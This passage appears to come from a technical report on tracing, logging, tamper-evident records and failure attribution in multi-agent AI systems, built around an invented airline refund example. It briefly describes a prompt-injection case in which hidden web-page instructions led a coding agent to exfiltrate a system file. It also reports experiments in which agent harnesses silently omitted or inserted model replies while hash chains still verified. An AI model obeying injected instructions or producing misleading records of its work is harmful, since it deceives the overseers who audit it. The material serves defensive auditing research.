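AgentSight then infers which model response each action belongs to. It uses records of which program started which, timing (an action within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a response) and matching text, such as a file name that appears in both. A second language model checks the combined record for suspicious behaviour. In one test, a web page with hidden instructions led a coding agent to send a system file containing user account details to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 raw events to 37, and the second model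 flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal.

Zheng and colleagues say that these signals "definitively" establish what caused what, which seems too strong. If two agents on the same machine receive responses within half a second of each other and then open the same file, timing and file names may not be enough to tell the agents apart.

The measured overhead was small. Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code on three tasks, three times each with AgentSight and three times without.

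| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling the repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The headline figure of "less than 3%" is the average of the three. With so few runs, and a model whose response times vary, a difference of about one second on the code-writing task could easily be chance. The test also used only one agent, so it doesn't establish the overhead on a server that runs hundreds.

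The airline can't use this method for agents that another company hosts, because the recorder has to run on the same machine as the agent. If an agent's software encrypts its traffic with a library that AgentSight doesn't monitor, the recorder would capture the agent's connections but not its text.

### What the survey of logging methods found

Wang and colleagues, in their November 2026 survey of agent logs, compare 16 studies of logging methods, including most of those above, in a table with ten yes-or-no criteria. Three concern where a method records: across a whole run, at individual calls to models and tools, or at exchanges between agents or other components. Five concern what it records: the context of the run, inputs and results, measurements such as time and cost, reasoning, and permissions. The last two distinguish recording inside the agent's software from interception outside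 it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that existing methods cover local calls to models and tools extensively but capture exchanges between agents less consistently. Besides recording both ends of an exchange, the log has to preserve who took part and how the two records are linked, for example through trace context.

They also find that fewer methods record reasoning and permissions than record inputs, outputs and timings. Software can observe a tool call directly, but it can record reasoning only if the model exposes it, and a permission only if someone has attached it to the action. Most methods work from inside the agent's software, and only a few also use interception from outside.

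These are mostly research tools, so the survey doesn't establish what companies have installed. Its categories may also somewhat overstate what the tools record. For example, Wang and colleagues credit AgentTrace with recording arguments and return values, but its wrapper stores summaries of them. For a reviewer who needs the exact words of a message, coverage is probably worse than the table suggests.

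### Whether anyone records the text

A tool that can record message text may not do so by default. The hosting company Cloudflare documents that, in its agent tracing, its own framework, Think, does not store messages or tool data by default, and neither does `wrapAISDK()`, its wrapper for a popular programming kit. Flue, another framework Cloudflare supports, stores messages, system instructions, tool arguments and results by default from version 2. All three produce the same kinds of span. If the airline built its coordinator with Think and its policy agent with Flue, the default settings would preserve "fee waived" as the policy agent read it, but not the coordinator's copy of the hotel's answer.

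Two Anthropic products differ in the same way. Niemi explains in *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* that Claude Code sends telemetry only after someone switches it on, and still hides prompts and tool arguments by default. Claude Cowork, which runs in Anthropic's desktop app, includes full details automatically once an administrator has set it up.

Gateways also differ in how they handle message contents. Cloudflare's *OpenTelemetry* lists prompts and model responses among the data that its AI Gateway exports, while Snowflake's *Add telemetry to your agent harness* describes capturing message contents as an optional setting.

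Privacy is the main reason for leaving text out. Cloudflare warns that messages and tool data can contain personal information and advises customers to record only what is safe to store. Price is less of an obstacle, at least at Cloudflare. From October 2026, its paid plan includes 20 million events a month, and each further million costs $0.60. A span counts as one event whether or not it contains text. At 60 spans per refund, the airline would use 18 million events a month. InfoQ (2026) cautions that internal spans, which the agent dashboard doesn't display, also count toward the total.

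Turning on text capture doesn't guarantee that the full text is recorded. Cloudflare limits the size of a span and may cut off long messages, reasoning and tool results. According to its documentation, traces are "not a complete or lossless record of a conversation". Some tools keep a summary in place of the original. A sample span from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) omits the arguments and gives the result as "10 issues returned, 3 open". A similar summary of the hotel's answer might read "fee waived", which would repeat the coordinator's mistake instead of revealing it.

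Customers have the least choice when the agent runs on someone else's servers. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced an export of OpenTelemetry traces as a public beta in October 2026. It covers direct calls to Anthropic's models, its software kits and Claude Managed Agents, which Anthropic hosts. The export sends traces to monitoring tools developers already use and should spare them some instrumentation work. But OpenTelemetry's conventions make message text optional, so a company can't assume that a trace in this format includes it.

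Hosted agents may also start their own helper agents, called subagents. LangChain's competing tracing tool can follow the main session of a Claude Managed Agent but cannot yet fully trace its subagents, whose events arrive in a separate stream. A customer who relies on that tool would miss much of what the subagents did.

### The hotel's side of the exchange

Like the restaurant's supplier, the hotel can use A2A and still keep its agent's instructions, tools and reasoning private. Better equipment at the airline won't change this. A wrapper in the coordinator, a gateway on the airline's network and an eBPF program on its server can all capture the hotel's reply, but none of them can record what happens inside the hotel's agent.

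This did no harm in the invented refund, because the hotel's answer was right and the airline had all the text it needed. Suppose instead that the hotel's agent had read last year's price list and answered "no fee". Its reply would look like a correct one. The airline could prove what the hotel's agent had said, which may be enough to settle who bears the loss, but it couldn't tell whether the cause was an old document, a faulty tool or an invention by the model. The hotel's records would contain the question and its agent's answer, but nothing about what the airline did next.

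Chen and colleagues provide some evidence of how much this hinders an investigator. They used software to identify the responsible agent and the faulty step in 220 failed runs. With complete traces, it found the right step in 30% of cases and the right agent in 66%. With only the agents' outputs, and not their inputs or the description of the system, the figures fell to 17% and 54%. The comparison with the airline is loose, since the experiment hid the inputs of every agent, while the airline would still have those of its own.

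Even inside one company, a model's reasoning is often unavailable. AgentTrace can store it only if the model's response contains it in a recognisable form, and a model proxy records only what the provider sends back.

### Notes, tickets and shared memory

Agents also communicate by leaving text where other agents will find it. Suppose the policy agent saves the note "hotel partner waives cancellation fees" in a shared memory store. Three weeks later the coordinator reads the note, so it doesn't ask the hotel. The note has the same effect as a message but, like any shared file, leaves the two agents' traces unconnected. A support ticket can do the same.

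A wrapper records the saving and reading of the note if both go through functions it covers. A tool gateway records them only if the memory store is behind it. A model proxy records the note's text, because it appears in the coordinator's prompt, but may not show that another agent wrote it.

The operating system gives the widest view of files. Zheng and colleagues used AgentSight to follow six Claude Code subagents developing software together, and it recorded 3,153 events even after combining related ones. The front-end and testing agents sometimes blocked each other because they needed the same locked files, and they retried repeatedly. A log of their messages might not have shown this, since they were affecting each other through the files. However, AgentSight records only that an agent opened a file, and the file's text appears only when an agent passes it to its model.

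Mishra and Sharad's common verbs could be a partial remedy. If every event includes an action and a target, a reviewer can search for anything that one agent wrote and another later read. In a busy company, this search would return many harmless pairs, and someone would still have to fetch the text and judge whether it influenced the second agent. The search also covers only monitored stores.

The table applies each method to the refund, with a shared note added. It assumes the airline has turned on text capture wherever the method allows it.

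| | Inside the agent's code | Model proxy | Mishra and Sharad's tool gateway | Operating system (AgentSight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel's reply to the coordinator | Full text, a preview or a summary, depending on the tool | Full text, in the coordinator's prompt | No text | Full text, in traffic to the model |
| "Fee waived" | Full text, a preview or a summary | Full text, in the coordinator's response and the policy agent's prompt | No text | Full text, in traffic to the model |
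| Coordinator's reasoning | If the model returns it | If the model returns it | No | If the model returns it |
| Refund payment | The call and its result | The model's request; the result only if the agent passes it to the model | The call, its target and its outcome | The network connection |
| Hotel agent's internal steps | No | No | No | No |
| Note in a shared file | If file access goes through covered functions | The text once a model reads it, perhaps without its author | Only if agents reach the file through the gateway | Which agent opened the file; the text once a model reads it |

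## What is kept: sampling, redaction, tamper evidence and retention

After the coordinator receives the hotel's answer, its instrumentation sends the span to a collector, a program that gathers spans from many services and forwards them to storage. On the way, the airline's software may discard the span, remove text from it or seal it against later changes, and a retention rule sets when it will be deleted. The airline makes all these choices before anyone notices that $400 is missing.

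### How much there is to store

The day's 600 million tokens take up 2.4 gigabytes, so six months of transcripts come to about 440 gigabytes, which would fit on a laptop. A day's spans without text take up only about 256 megabytes, assuming 60 spans per refund and Dapper's average of 426 bytes per span.

This estimate assumes that the airline stores each piece of text once. A tool that saves the whole prompt with every model call needs more space, because each prompt repeats the conversation so far. If a transcript grows in ten equal steps, the ten prompts together are 5.5 times as long as the finished transcript. The airline would then need about 13 gigabytes a day, or 2.4 terabytes for six months.

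That is still cheap for a company that sells airline tickets. Storage space alone is a weak reason to discard traces from a system of this size, though it would be a stronger one at a thousand times the traffic. Companies also discard traces because some monitoring products charge by the event, because recording can slow a busy service (as Google found with Dapper), and because the text contains things they would rather not keep.

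### Which traces survive

Trace sampling means keeping only some traces. With head sampling, software decides when a request begins whether to keep its trace. With tail sampling, the collector holds a request's spans until it ends, then decides with the whole trace available.

Head sampling is cheap, since software does almost no work for a request it won't keep. But it fails badly if every service makes its own random choice. If each of *n* services independently keeps a share *p* of its traces, a complete trace survives with probability *p* to the power *n*. The refund involves four services (the coordinator, the hotel's agent, the policy agent and the payments server), and if each keeps 10%, the result is:

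```
0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 request in 10,000
```

The airline would get one complete trace a day, on average, plus fragments of about 3,400 others. If the coordinator instead decides once whether to keep each trace and the other services follow that decision, the airline would keep 1,000 complete traces a day, with each service storing as much as before.

The "sampled" flag in the traceparent header passes this decision along, although the receiver may ignore it. Services can reach the same decision without the flag by treating the random part of the trace identifier as a number and keeping the trace if that number falls in the lowest tenth of the range. If the hotel can keep only 5% of traces, it keeps the lowest twentieth, all of which are also among the airline's 10%. Together, the two companies then have complete records of 5% of traces, compared with 0.5% if they chose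 independently. The method fails if the hotel starts a new trace with its own identifier, as a cautious hotel might.

A perfectly coordinated 10% sample still loses the traces of nine out of ten wrong refunds. The Dapper paper argues that this matters little for common faults. A fault that affects one request in a hundred would appear in about ten of the airline's sampled traces every day. But if the coordinator drops a condition only five times a day, there is a 59% chance that the day's sample includes none of those cases. And an auditor settling a dispute about one customer's refund needs the trace of that particular refund.

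Tail sampling lets the collector check traces for problems before discarding any, but rules based on errors and latency would probably miss the $400 mistake. A typical set of rules might keep every trace that contains an error, every trace that lasted more than 30 seconds, and 1% of the rest. The request that led to the mistake did everything the coordinator asked, took 11.4 seconds, and produced no spans with an error status. Its trace would have a 1% chance of being kept, compared with 10% under plain head sampling at a 10% rate.

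The airline would do better with a rule such as "keep every refund above $300", because whoever writes it needs to know only where a mistake would be expensive and doesn't have to predict the mistake. "Keep every refund paid in full where the booking has a cancellation fee" would have saved this trace, but anyone who had thought of that rule could have had the payments server check for the fee before paying. Slow replies are also a problem for tail sampling. If the hotel doesn't answer until the next morning, the collector has to hold the evening's spans overnight or decide whether to keep them before the answer arrives.

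Sampling also limits what an auditor can conclude. The airline might claim that every refund in September followed its policy. An auditor could disprove this with a single sampled trace but could not establish it with any number of them. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, counts such a claim as supported only if there is evidence that the records captured every action the claim covers and that each action complied.

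For the airline, it seems sensible to sample the timing data and keep every message between agents. The messages total only 240 megabytes a day and contain both halves of the mistake.

### Removing the text

Keeping every message means keeping what customers wrote, including card numbers and reasons for cancelling, such as an illness or a death in the family. Companies can reduce this in several ways. Here is the hotel's reply under three of them, with an invented reference and an invented, shortened hash:

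```
full text    waived if cancelled before 6 pm
masked       waived if cancelled before [TIME]
kept apart   see text store, message 207
hashed       b81f
```

Masking software replaces sensitive details with labels, but it has to select them before anyone knows what an investigator will need. In this case it has removed the hour, perhaps because travel times can help identify a passenger. A reviewer could still see that the coordinator dropped a condition, but not whether the customer had met it, so nobody could tell whether the airline lost money. If every name becomes [NAME], nobody can later tell whether one customer claimed five refunds. Consistent pseudonyms, such as CUSTOMER-17, link a customer's claims but make it easier to work out who the customer is. Masking software can recognise a card number by its pattern, but it can miss identifying descriptions that have no set pattern, such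 as "the pilot whose wedding was in the papers".

The airline can also store the text in a separate database that fewer people can open and that has an earlier deletion date. Each span then contains only a reference to the text. Nothing is lost while both exist, although an engineer without access to the text has only timings and success codes to work with. Once the airline deletes the text, nobody can search old traffic for a newly discovered kind of fault.

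A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that changes if the text does. The tool from Seyedghorban and colleagues lets software match each sending span with its receiving span, using the hashes and a message identifier. But if the airline kept only the hashes, it couldn't read or search its messages. It also couldn't tell whether two hashes differed because of a changed price or an extra space, since either produces a completely different hash.

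Short messages can also be guessed from their hashes. An insider who suspects that a message said "fee waived" can hash those words and compare the result, or try all 10,000 possible values of a four-digit booking number. Mixing a secret value into each hash prevents such guessing, but then the hotel can't compare its copy with the airline's unless it has the secret too.

Of the three, storing the text separately loses the least information, and the airline can still mask or delete the text later. The airline can't reverse masking or hashing unless it kept the original.

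### Sealing the record

Suppose the airline and the hotel are arguing over the $400, and the airline produces a log in which the hotel's reply was only "waived". The hotel needs a way to tell whether anyone has edited the log. Cryptographers worked on this problem long before AI agents existed. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a sealing system for agent records, traces the idea of linking records by their hashes to a time-stamping method by Haber and Stornetta.

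In a hash chain, every entry includes the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization system for agents that computes each entry's hash from the previous hash, a sequence number and the entry's own fields. Three entries from the refund could look like this, again with invented, shortened hashes:

```
no.  entry                                                   previous  hash
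1    hotel to coordinator: waived if cancelled before 6 pm   0000      a41c
2    coordinator to policy agent: fee waived                 a41c      7d09
3    coordinator to payments server: refund 8841 in full     7d09      e6b2
```

If someone shortens entry 1 to "waived", anyone who recalculates its hash will find that it no longer matches a41c, the value stored in entry 2. Deleting entry 2 leaves a gap in the entry numbers, and entry 3 refers to a hash that isn't there.

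A more determined forger would change entry 1 and then recalculate everything after it. The new chain would be consistent, but its last hash would no longer be e6b2. Only someone who had saved the old value could tell. The system in *aiAuthZ* therefore provides the latest hash on request, so that the operator can save it outside the system, in storage that nobody can overwrite. It matters who controls that storage because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, a log that an organisation runs within its own systems may show signs of tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the organisation.

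A digital signature also shows who wrote a message. The hotel's agent signs its reply with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly those words. The airline can't alter the reply without invalidating the signature, and the hotel can't easily deny having sent it. The hotel's signature is much stronger evidence than the airline's signature on its own log, since the airline could change an entry and sign it again. *NovaFabric* combines signatures with trusted timestamps, in which a separate service confirms that a record existed at a certain time.

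With a hash chain, the hotel would have to go through the whole log to check one entry, and the log also covers other customers and other hotels. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs:

```
                 root = hash of (P and H3)
                 /                       \
      P = hash of (H1 and H2)             H3
          /            \                   |
         H1            H2                  |
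         |             |                   |
      entry 1       entry 2             entry 3
```

Suppose the airline gave the hotel the root on the evening of the refund. To prove later that the hotel's reply is in the log, the airline sends entry 1 with H2 and H3. The hotel hashes the entry to get H1, combines H1 with H2 to get P, and combines P with H3. If the result equals the root it received that evening, the entry was in the log then and nobody has changed it since. The hotel doesn't need to see the text of the other two entries.

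The proof grows very slowly with the size of the log. For the airline's 120,000 daily messages, it needs at most 17 hashes, or 544 bytes with the common SHA-256 hash function. *Right to History* (2026), which applies such trees to agents' actions, cites a calculation by Crosby and Wallach that 3 kilobytes of proof are enough for a log of 80 million events. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. Certificate Transparency, the public system that records the certificates websites use to prove their identity, has used this method for billions of certificates.

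The cryptography is well established, but few agent systems use it. Wang and colleagues' survey of agent traces found little reporting of tamper-evident records. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Only three had a log that the software could add to but not alter. A language model inspected the frameworks by reading their source code. A second model, from another company, agreed with fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave partial credit on the other.

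### A sealed record can still be false

The chain above would be just as valid if the coordinator's software had written "waived" in entry 1 from the start. Dai and colleagues tested this with aider, a coding tool. Its harness, the program that calls tools for the model and records what happened, kept a hash chain over its own record. In 14 runs they made the harness leave out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model hadn't written. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

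Harnesses also omit things without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, another coding tool, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, 19 of 28 runs with one company's model had incomplete records, with no sign of a gap. Across all the tools tested, Dai and colleagues judged 33 of 365 unaltered records misleading, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. A hash chain would not have caught these faults, because it only detects changes made after a record is written.

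Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal such changes either. Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records and asked language models and people whether anyone had tampered with them. One model identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the clean ones. Another caught 85%, but it also suspected 42% of the clean ones. Human readers caught 37% by majority vote. The team had worked hard to make the alterations inconspicuous, so clumsier ones would probably be easier to find.

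Designers of sealing systems often acknowledge this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), for example, lists completeness as a non-goal because the recorder protects only the events that reach it.

Zhao gives a short proof that better seals cannot remove the limit. Two possible versions of September illustrate it. In the first, the coordinator issued two refunds, both within policy. In the second, it also issued a third that broke the policy, and its software left that refund out of the log. The log, its hashes and its signatures are the same in both versions, so an auditor who reads only that log must reach the same verdict. "Every refund followed the policy" would be wrong in the second version, and "some refund broke the policy" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is that the claim is undecidable.

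The proof assumes that the agent's operator may omit actions but never invents them. The aider experiment shows that software can do both, so a real auditor may be worse off than the one in the proof.

### Comparing two records of the same message

An auditor can learn more by comparing a log with a second record kept by another party. The coordinator's message to the hotel should appear in the airline's log as sent and in the hotel's log as received. If both companies store a message identifier and a hash of the message, software can compare the logs without either company handing over the text.

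| Airline's log | Hotel's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Message 207, hash b81f | Message 207, hash b81f | Both recorded the same text |
| Message 207, hash b81f | Message 207, hash 44ce | The text changed on the way, one side altered its record, or the two store text in different formats |
| Message 207 | Nothing | The message got lost, the hotel left it out, or the airline invented it |
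| Nothing | Message 207 | The airline left it out, or the hotel invented it |

Software has to compare the logs in both directions. If it only looked up the airline's entries in the hotel's log, it would find messages missing from the hotel's log but not those missing from the airline's.

Dai and colleagues tested a version of this for single agents. They kept a ledger, outside the harness, of what passed between harness and model and of the programs that ran, and compared it with the harness's record. On runs with one company's model, with all the rules fixed in advance, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. On another set, in five formats, it detected 109 of 115. All of the readers did far worse. However, the researchers ran the agents and the ledger in a controlled environment, and each altered record differed from the original in one place.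 Two companies with different clocks, formats and retry rules would probably get more false alarms.

Zhao works through an invented case of such a comparison. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Its policy requires a grant, a formal permission that a person approves, before an email with an attachment goes out. The agent keeps a log, an authorization server records the grants, and a mail gateway records the deliveries. For one email, all three records agree. A second has only a confirmation in the agent's chat window and no grant on the server, which disproves the firm's claim. For a third, the firm lost the server's log while moving its storage, so nobody can tell whether a grant existed. Finally, the gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's signed and verified log lists only three. The agent may have sent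 the extra one, or a person may have used the same account.

The lost log is a reason to compare records daily instead of waiting for a dispute, by which time one side may have deleted its copy. The second record also has to come from an independent source. The coordinator and the policy agent both record "fee waived", but if the same team built both with the same framework, one bug could remove the message from both records. A gateway run by a different department is a better second source, and the hotel is better still because it has its own reasons to keep an accurate record.

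Comparing the sent and received messages would not reveal the $400 mistake, because the policy agent received exactly what the coordinator sent. But it would give an investigator good grounds to believe that the recorded words were the ones the agents exchanged.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that require logs specifically from AI systems. Its logging duties cover "high-risk" systems, mainly those used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and those that serve as safety components in products covered by Annex I. The duties probably don't cover the airline's refund system, but they would very likely apply if the airline used similar agents to screen job applicants.

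*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to technically allow the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and supervise its operation. The Act lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, which must record, for example, when each use began and ended and who verified the results.

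Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers log-keeping by providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed and market it under their own name. Article 26 covers log-keeping by deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both groups must keep the automatically generated logs "to the extent such logs are under their control", for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. Other laws can change that period, and both articles specifically mention data protection law.

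These duties do not apply yet. The whole Act was due to apply by August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the duties until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus did not change the wording of the three logging articles.

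Article 12 does not mention messages between agents, sampling or tamper evidence. A message that changes which applicant gets an interview is surely relevant to monitoring the system, so a company would be unwise to leave it out of the log. But the article doesn't specify whether the log must contain the message's text or only the fact that one agent contacted another. A company that logged 10% of its traces would have to argue that this gave a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", which seems difficult when each trace records a decision about a person.

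The phrase "under their control" matters most when agents belong to different companies. If the airline's recruitment agent asks another company's agent to check a diploma, the airline has to keep the answer that appears in its own logs. It doesn't have to keep a record of how the other agent reached that answer, and the other company may not have to either.

Article 25, which the Omnibus amended, may help because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and a company whose tools or services it uses to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus makes breaches of this duty subject to fines. The article doesn't mention logs, so the parties would have to write the exchange of trace records into the contract. The Commission must also publish guidelines on Articles 12, 25 and 26, which could answer some of these questions.

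*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs won't satisfy Article 12, because serious failures often come from unclear roles and poor delegation, which lists of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't capture. The paper is about people working with AI systems, but its argument seems to apply between agents too, since the refund mistake arose from a handover between two of them.

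Standards bodies are working on more detailed rules. Zhao lists their state in September 2026:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging by AI systems | Final draft |
| prEN 18229-1, a European standard | Logging, as part of a framework for trustworthy AI | Awaiting approval |
| NIST AI 300-1, from the US standards institute | Public documentation of datasets and models | First public draft, July 2026 |
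| NIST AI 200-2 | Evaluation of AI systems | First public draft, August 2026 |
| AIMS, from the internet standards body IETF | Identity and authorization of agents | Working draft, September 2026 |

Zhao could not read the two logging standards. The NIST document on documentation leaves whole AI systems to future work, so it doesn't help with messages between agents. AIMS comes closest to the problem because it requires tamper-evident audit records, but its minimum fields include the requested action without the details that determine its effect. A record that met only this minimum could show that the coordinator asked for a refund without showing the amount.

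### Privacy against audit

An auditor may need the exact wording of messages that other people want kept private. The customer may not want strangers to read why they cancelled, and the hotel may not want the airline's auditors to see the rates it offers to other partners. EU data protection law generally requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, and no longer than necessary. Zhao similarly recommends that an independent record contain only the fields an auditor needs to reach a decision.

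Encryption partly satisfies both sides. The system in *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of every event by default and lets the operator disclose them one event at a time. The airline could disclose the three entries for the disputed refund and keep the rest of the day's traffic encrypted. An auditor can also check one company's text against the other's hash. If the airline produces the hotel's reply and the reply's hash matches the one in the hotel's log, the auditor can rely on the wording without reading anything else in the hotel's files.

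A sealed log can also allow deletion. In the system that *aiAuthZ* describes, the chain's hashes cover a digest of each message and the decision taken, not the encrypted text. When the retention period ends, the software erases the text, marks the entry as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain. An auditor can still verify that a decision was made and what its outcome was. But if the airline erased the refund's text before anyone complained, the remaining records would show only an approved refund and a successful payment, and nobody could establish why the $400 was paid.

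*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* recommends keeping sensitive records off the blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold copies of, and publishing only their hashes there. But if a message is short and its hash includes no secret value, anyone can test guesses at the text against the hash, and nobody can withdraw the hash afterward.

Opening one event at a time works for an auditor who already has a disputed refund, but not for a reviewer looking for unreported faults, who doesn't know which events to open. Zhao's advice to keep only the necessary fields has the same problem, because someone has to choose the fields before knowing what will go wrong. An airline that had listed "fee status" as a necessary field would probably have recorded "waived" and discarded the hour.

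For systems like the airline's, it may be best to keep the full text in a separate store for a limited time, let reviewers search all of it under strict access rules, and keep the hashes and outcomes for longer. The time limit should depend on how long complaints take to arrive. If customers and hotels usually dispute a charge within three months, deleting the text after 30 days would remove most of the evidence before anyone asked for it. The airline also has to decide whether reviewers can include another company's language model, since using one would mean sending that company the text the access rules are meant to protect.

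## How investigators work out which agent caused a failure

Suppose the accounts department notices the missing $400 within a week, and the airline has kept the trace and the full text of every message. An engineer has to find out which agent went wrong, and at which step. Researchers call this failure attribution. One refund takes a few minutes to read, but longer runs are slow to review. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) reports that experts needed about 31 minutes each for runs that averaged 33 steps. Many researchers are therefore trying to get language models to do the job.

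### Who called whom, and who used what

The parent and child spans of the refund give this graph:

```
coordinator --> hotel agent
coordinator --> policy agent
coordinator --> payments server
```

Every arrow starts at the coordinator. The graph would look the same whether the coordinator quoted the hotel's reply in full, shortened it or ignored it. The timestamps show that the reply came before the message to the policy agent, but not what the coordinator did with it.

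The engineer can build a different graph from the text. Here an arrow means that the writer of the later text used the earlier one:

```
A  customer, 8:15 pm     "cancel booking 8841 and refund me"
B  hotel agent           "waived if cancelled before 6 pm"
C  coordinator           "fee waived"
D  policy agent          full refund approved
E  coordinator           issue_refund, booking 8841, full

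A --> E   the booking number
B --> C   "waived", without "if cancelled before 6 pm"
C --> D   the only information about the fee
D --> E   permission to pay in full
```

The arrow from B to C lets an investigator compare the two texts and easily see the missing condition. The graph should also have an arrow from the time of the customer's request to C or D, but it has none because no agent compared 8:15 pm with 6 pm.

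*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to draw these arrows. The model first works out how the system pairs requests with results, and ordinary code applies those rules to the whole run. The model then adds an arrow wherever a later step used earlier content, with a note on what it used. In one example, a browsing agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, an assistant compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 answers that they share five films, when the correct number is six. The table listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the assistant had put the film ranked just below it in the top ten instead. An investigator who follows the arrows back from the answer can compare the assistant's reading with the table and see that the assistant misread it.

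The arrows are still guesses about influence. The coordinator's model processed its whole prompt, so it might have taken "fee waived" from an old note about the hotel rather than from the reply. The note on an arrow can also be too vague to help. "Coordinator passes on the waiver" would accurately describe the arrow from B to C, but an engineer who read only that would miss the mistake. The graph is most useful for choosing which texts to compare.

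### Order without a shared clock

An agent can't have used a message before receiving it, so the engineer needs to know the order of events. Timestamps from two companies may not show that order, because their clocks may disagree. If the hotel's clock runs three minutes fast, the hotel's log shows the reply leaving at 20:34:07 and the airline's log shows it arriving at 20:31:07.

Computer scientists get around this by defining order without clocks. Event X happened before event Y if one of these is true:

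- X and Y took place in the same program, and X came first.
- X is the sending of a message, and Y is its receipt.
- A chain of such steps leads from X to Y.

If neither event happened before the other, the two are concurrent, and neither influenced the other through the messages in the record.

A program can track this order with a counter called a logical clock. The program adds one to the counter at each event and sends the current number with every message. The receiver sets its own counter to one more than the larger of the two numbers.

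```
coordinator sends question to hotel     1
hotel agent receives question           2
hotel agent sends reply                 3
coordinator receives reply              4
coordinator sends "fee waived"          5
policy agent receives "fee waived"      6
```

The numbers rise along every chain of messages, whatever time the clocks show. A higher number doesn't prove that one event led to another, since an unrelated event at the hotel can also have the number 2. The two companies don't need a counter if each log keeps its own events in order and records message identifiers, because software can rebuild the chains by matching each message sent with the same message received.

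Causal order can rule out an explanation but can't confirm one. It also depends on a complete record. If two agents communicate through a shared file and nothing in the record links the read to the write, the two events look concurrent.

### Following a claim back to its source

Provenance is the history of a piece of information: where it came from and what happened to it on the way. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of agent traces, record it as a graph with labelled relations. They draw on a W3C model that separates things, the activities that produce them and the agents responsible. Simplified, the entry for the coordinator's claim might look like this:

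```
claim           "fee waived"
written by      coordinator
produced in     model call after the hotel's reply
derived from    the hotel's reply
supported by    nothing
```

Wang and colleagues call a claim attributed to a genuine source that doesn't support it an "attributable hallucination". If software finds a path from a source to a claim but no record of whether the source supports the claim, their scheme marks the link only as a "candidate". They also catalogued benchmarks for this kind of work and found none that tests the complete chain from source to outcome.

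Sometimes the chain of causes starts outside the agents. *TRACE* (2026) describes a planted fault in which an instruction file exempted invoices under $50,000 from a procurement review, although the company's policy set the limit at $25,000. An agent handling a $45,000 invoice followed the file and skipped the review. An investigator can find the outdated line by following links from the threshold to the file and from the file to the policy it should have matched. An investigator who had to name an agent would blame this one, even though it followed its instructions.

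### Searching the record for the decisive step

Most attribution methods look for a single decisive step, which Deng and colleagues define as the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the refund example, that step is the message "fee waived". Three simple methods give a language model the finished record and differ in how much of it the model reads at a time.

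In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole record and names an agent and a step. For the refund, this takes one request of about 60,000 tokens. The model can see the outcome, but it has to find one short phrase in all that text.

In the step-by-step method, the model rereads the record from the beginning, adding one step each time, and stops at the first step it considers a mistake. It would reach "fee waived" soon after reading the hotel's reply, which is a good time to notice that the two differ. However, if the model wrongly flags an earlier step, the search ends there. The rereading also uses many tokens and could total 330,000 for a refund with ten equal steps.

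With binary search, the model decides which half of the record contains the mistake, splits that half in two and repeats. A run of 32 steps takes only five decisions, but one wrong decision permanently excludes the step with the mistake. In the refund case, a split could also fall between the hotel's reply and "fee waived". The model may then examine one without the other, and each looks fine alone.

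Newer methods give the model more help. AgentRx checks the run against explicit constraints and passes confirmed violations to a model that assigns the blame. The constraint "always pass on the hotel's conditions" would point to the coordinator's message, while "deduct any fee owed" would point to the later payment. DeFA has a model list suspicious steps and follow the arrows back to their sources and forward to their effects before assigning blame. For long runs, it first condenses oversized steps and summarises distant parts of the record, so a detail such as "before 6 pm" might be lost before the search begins.

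### Changing a step and running it again

All these methods produce an opinion, which the engineer can test. The engineer restores the run to the point just before the suspect message, replaces "fee waived" with "waived if cancelled before 6 pm", and lets the agents continue. If the policy agent now refuses the full refund, the original message probably contributed to the failure.

Software restores the run by replaying the recorded model and tool responses up to the chosen step, then lets the agents act freely. The payments server has to be a test copy, or the customer gets another refund. The hotel's agent belongs to another company, so the engineer has to use its recorded reply. If the changed run leads the coordinator to ask the hotel's agent something new, there is no recorded answer.

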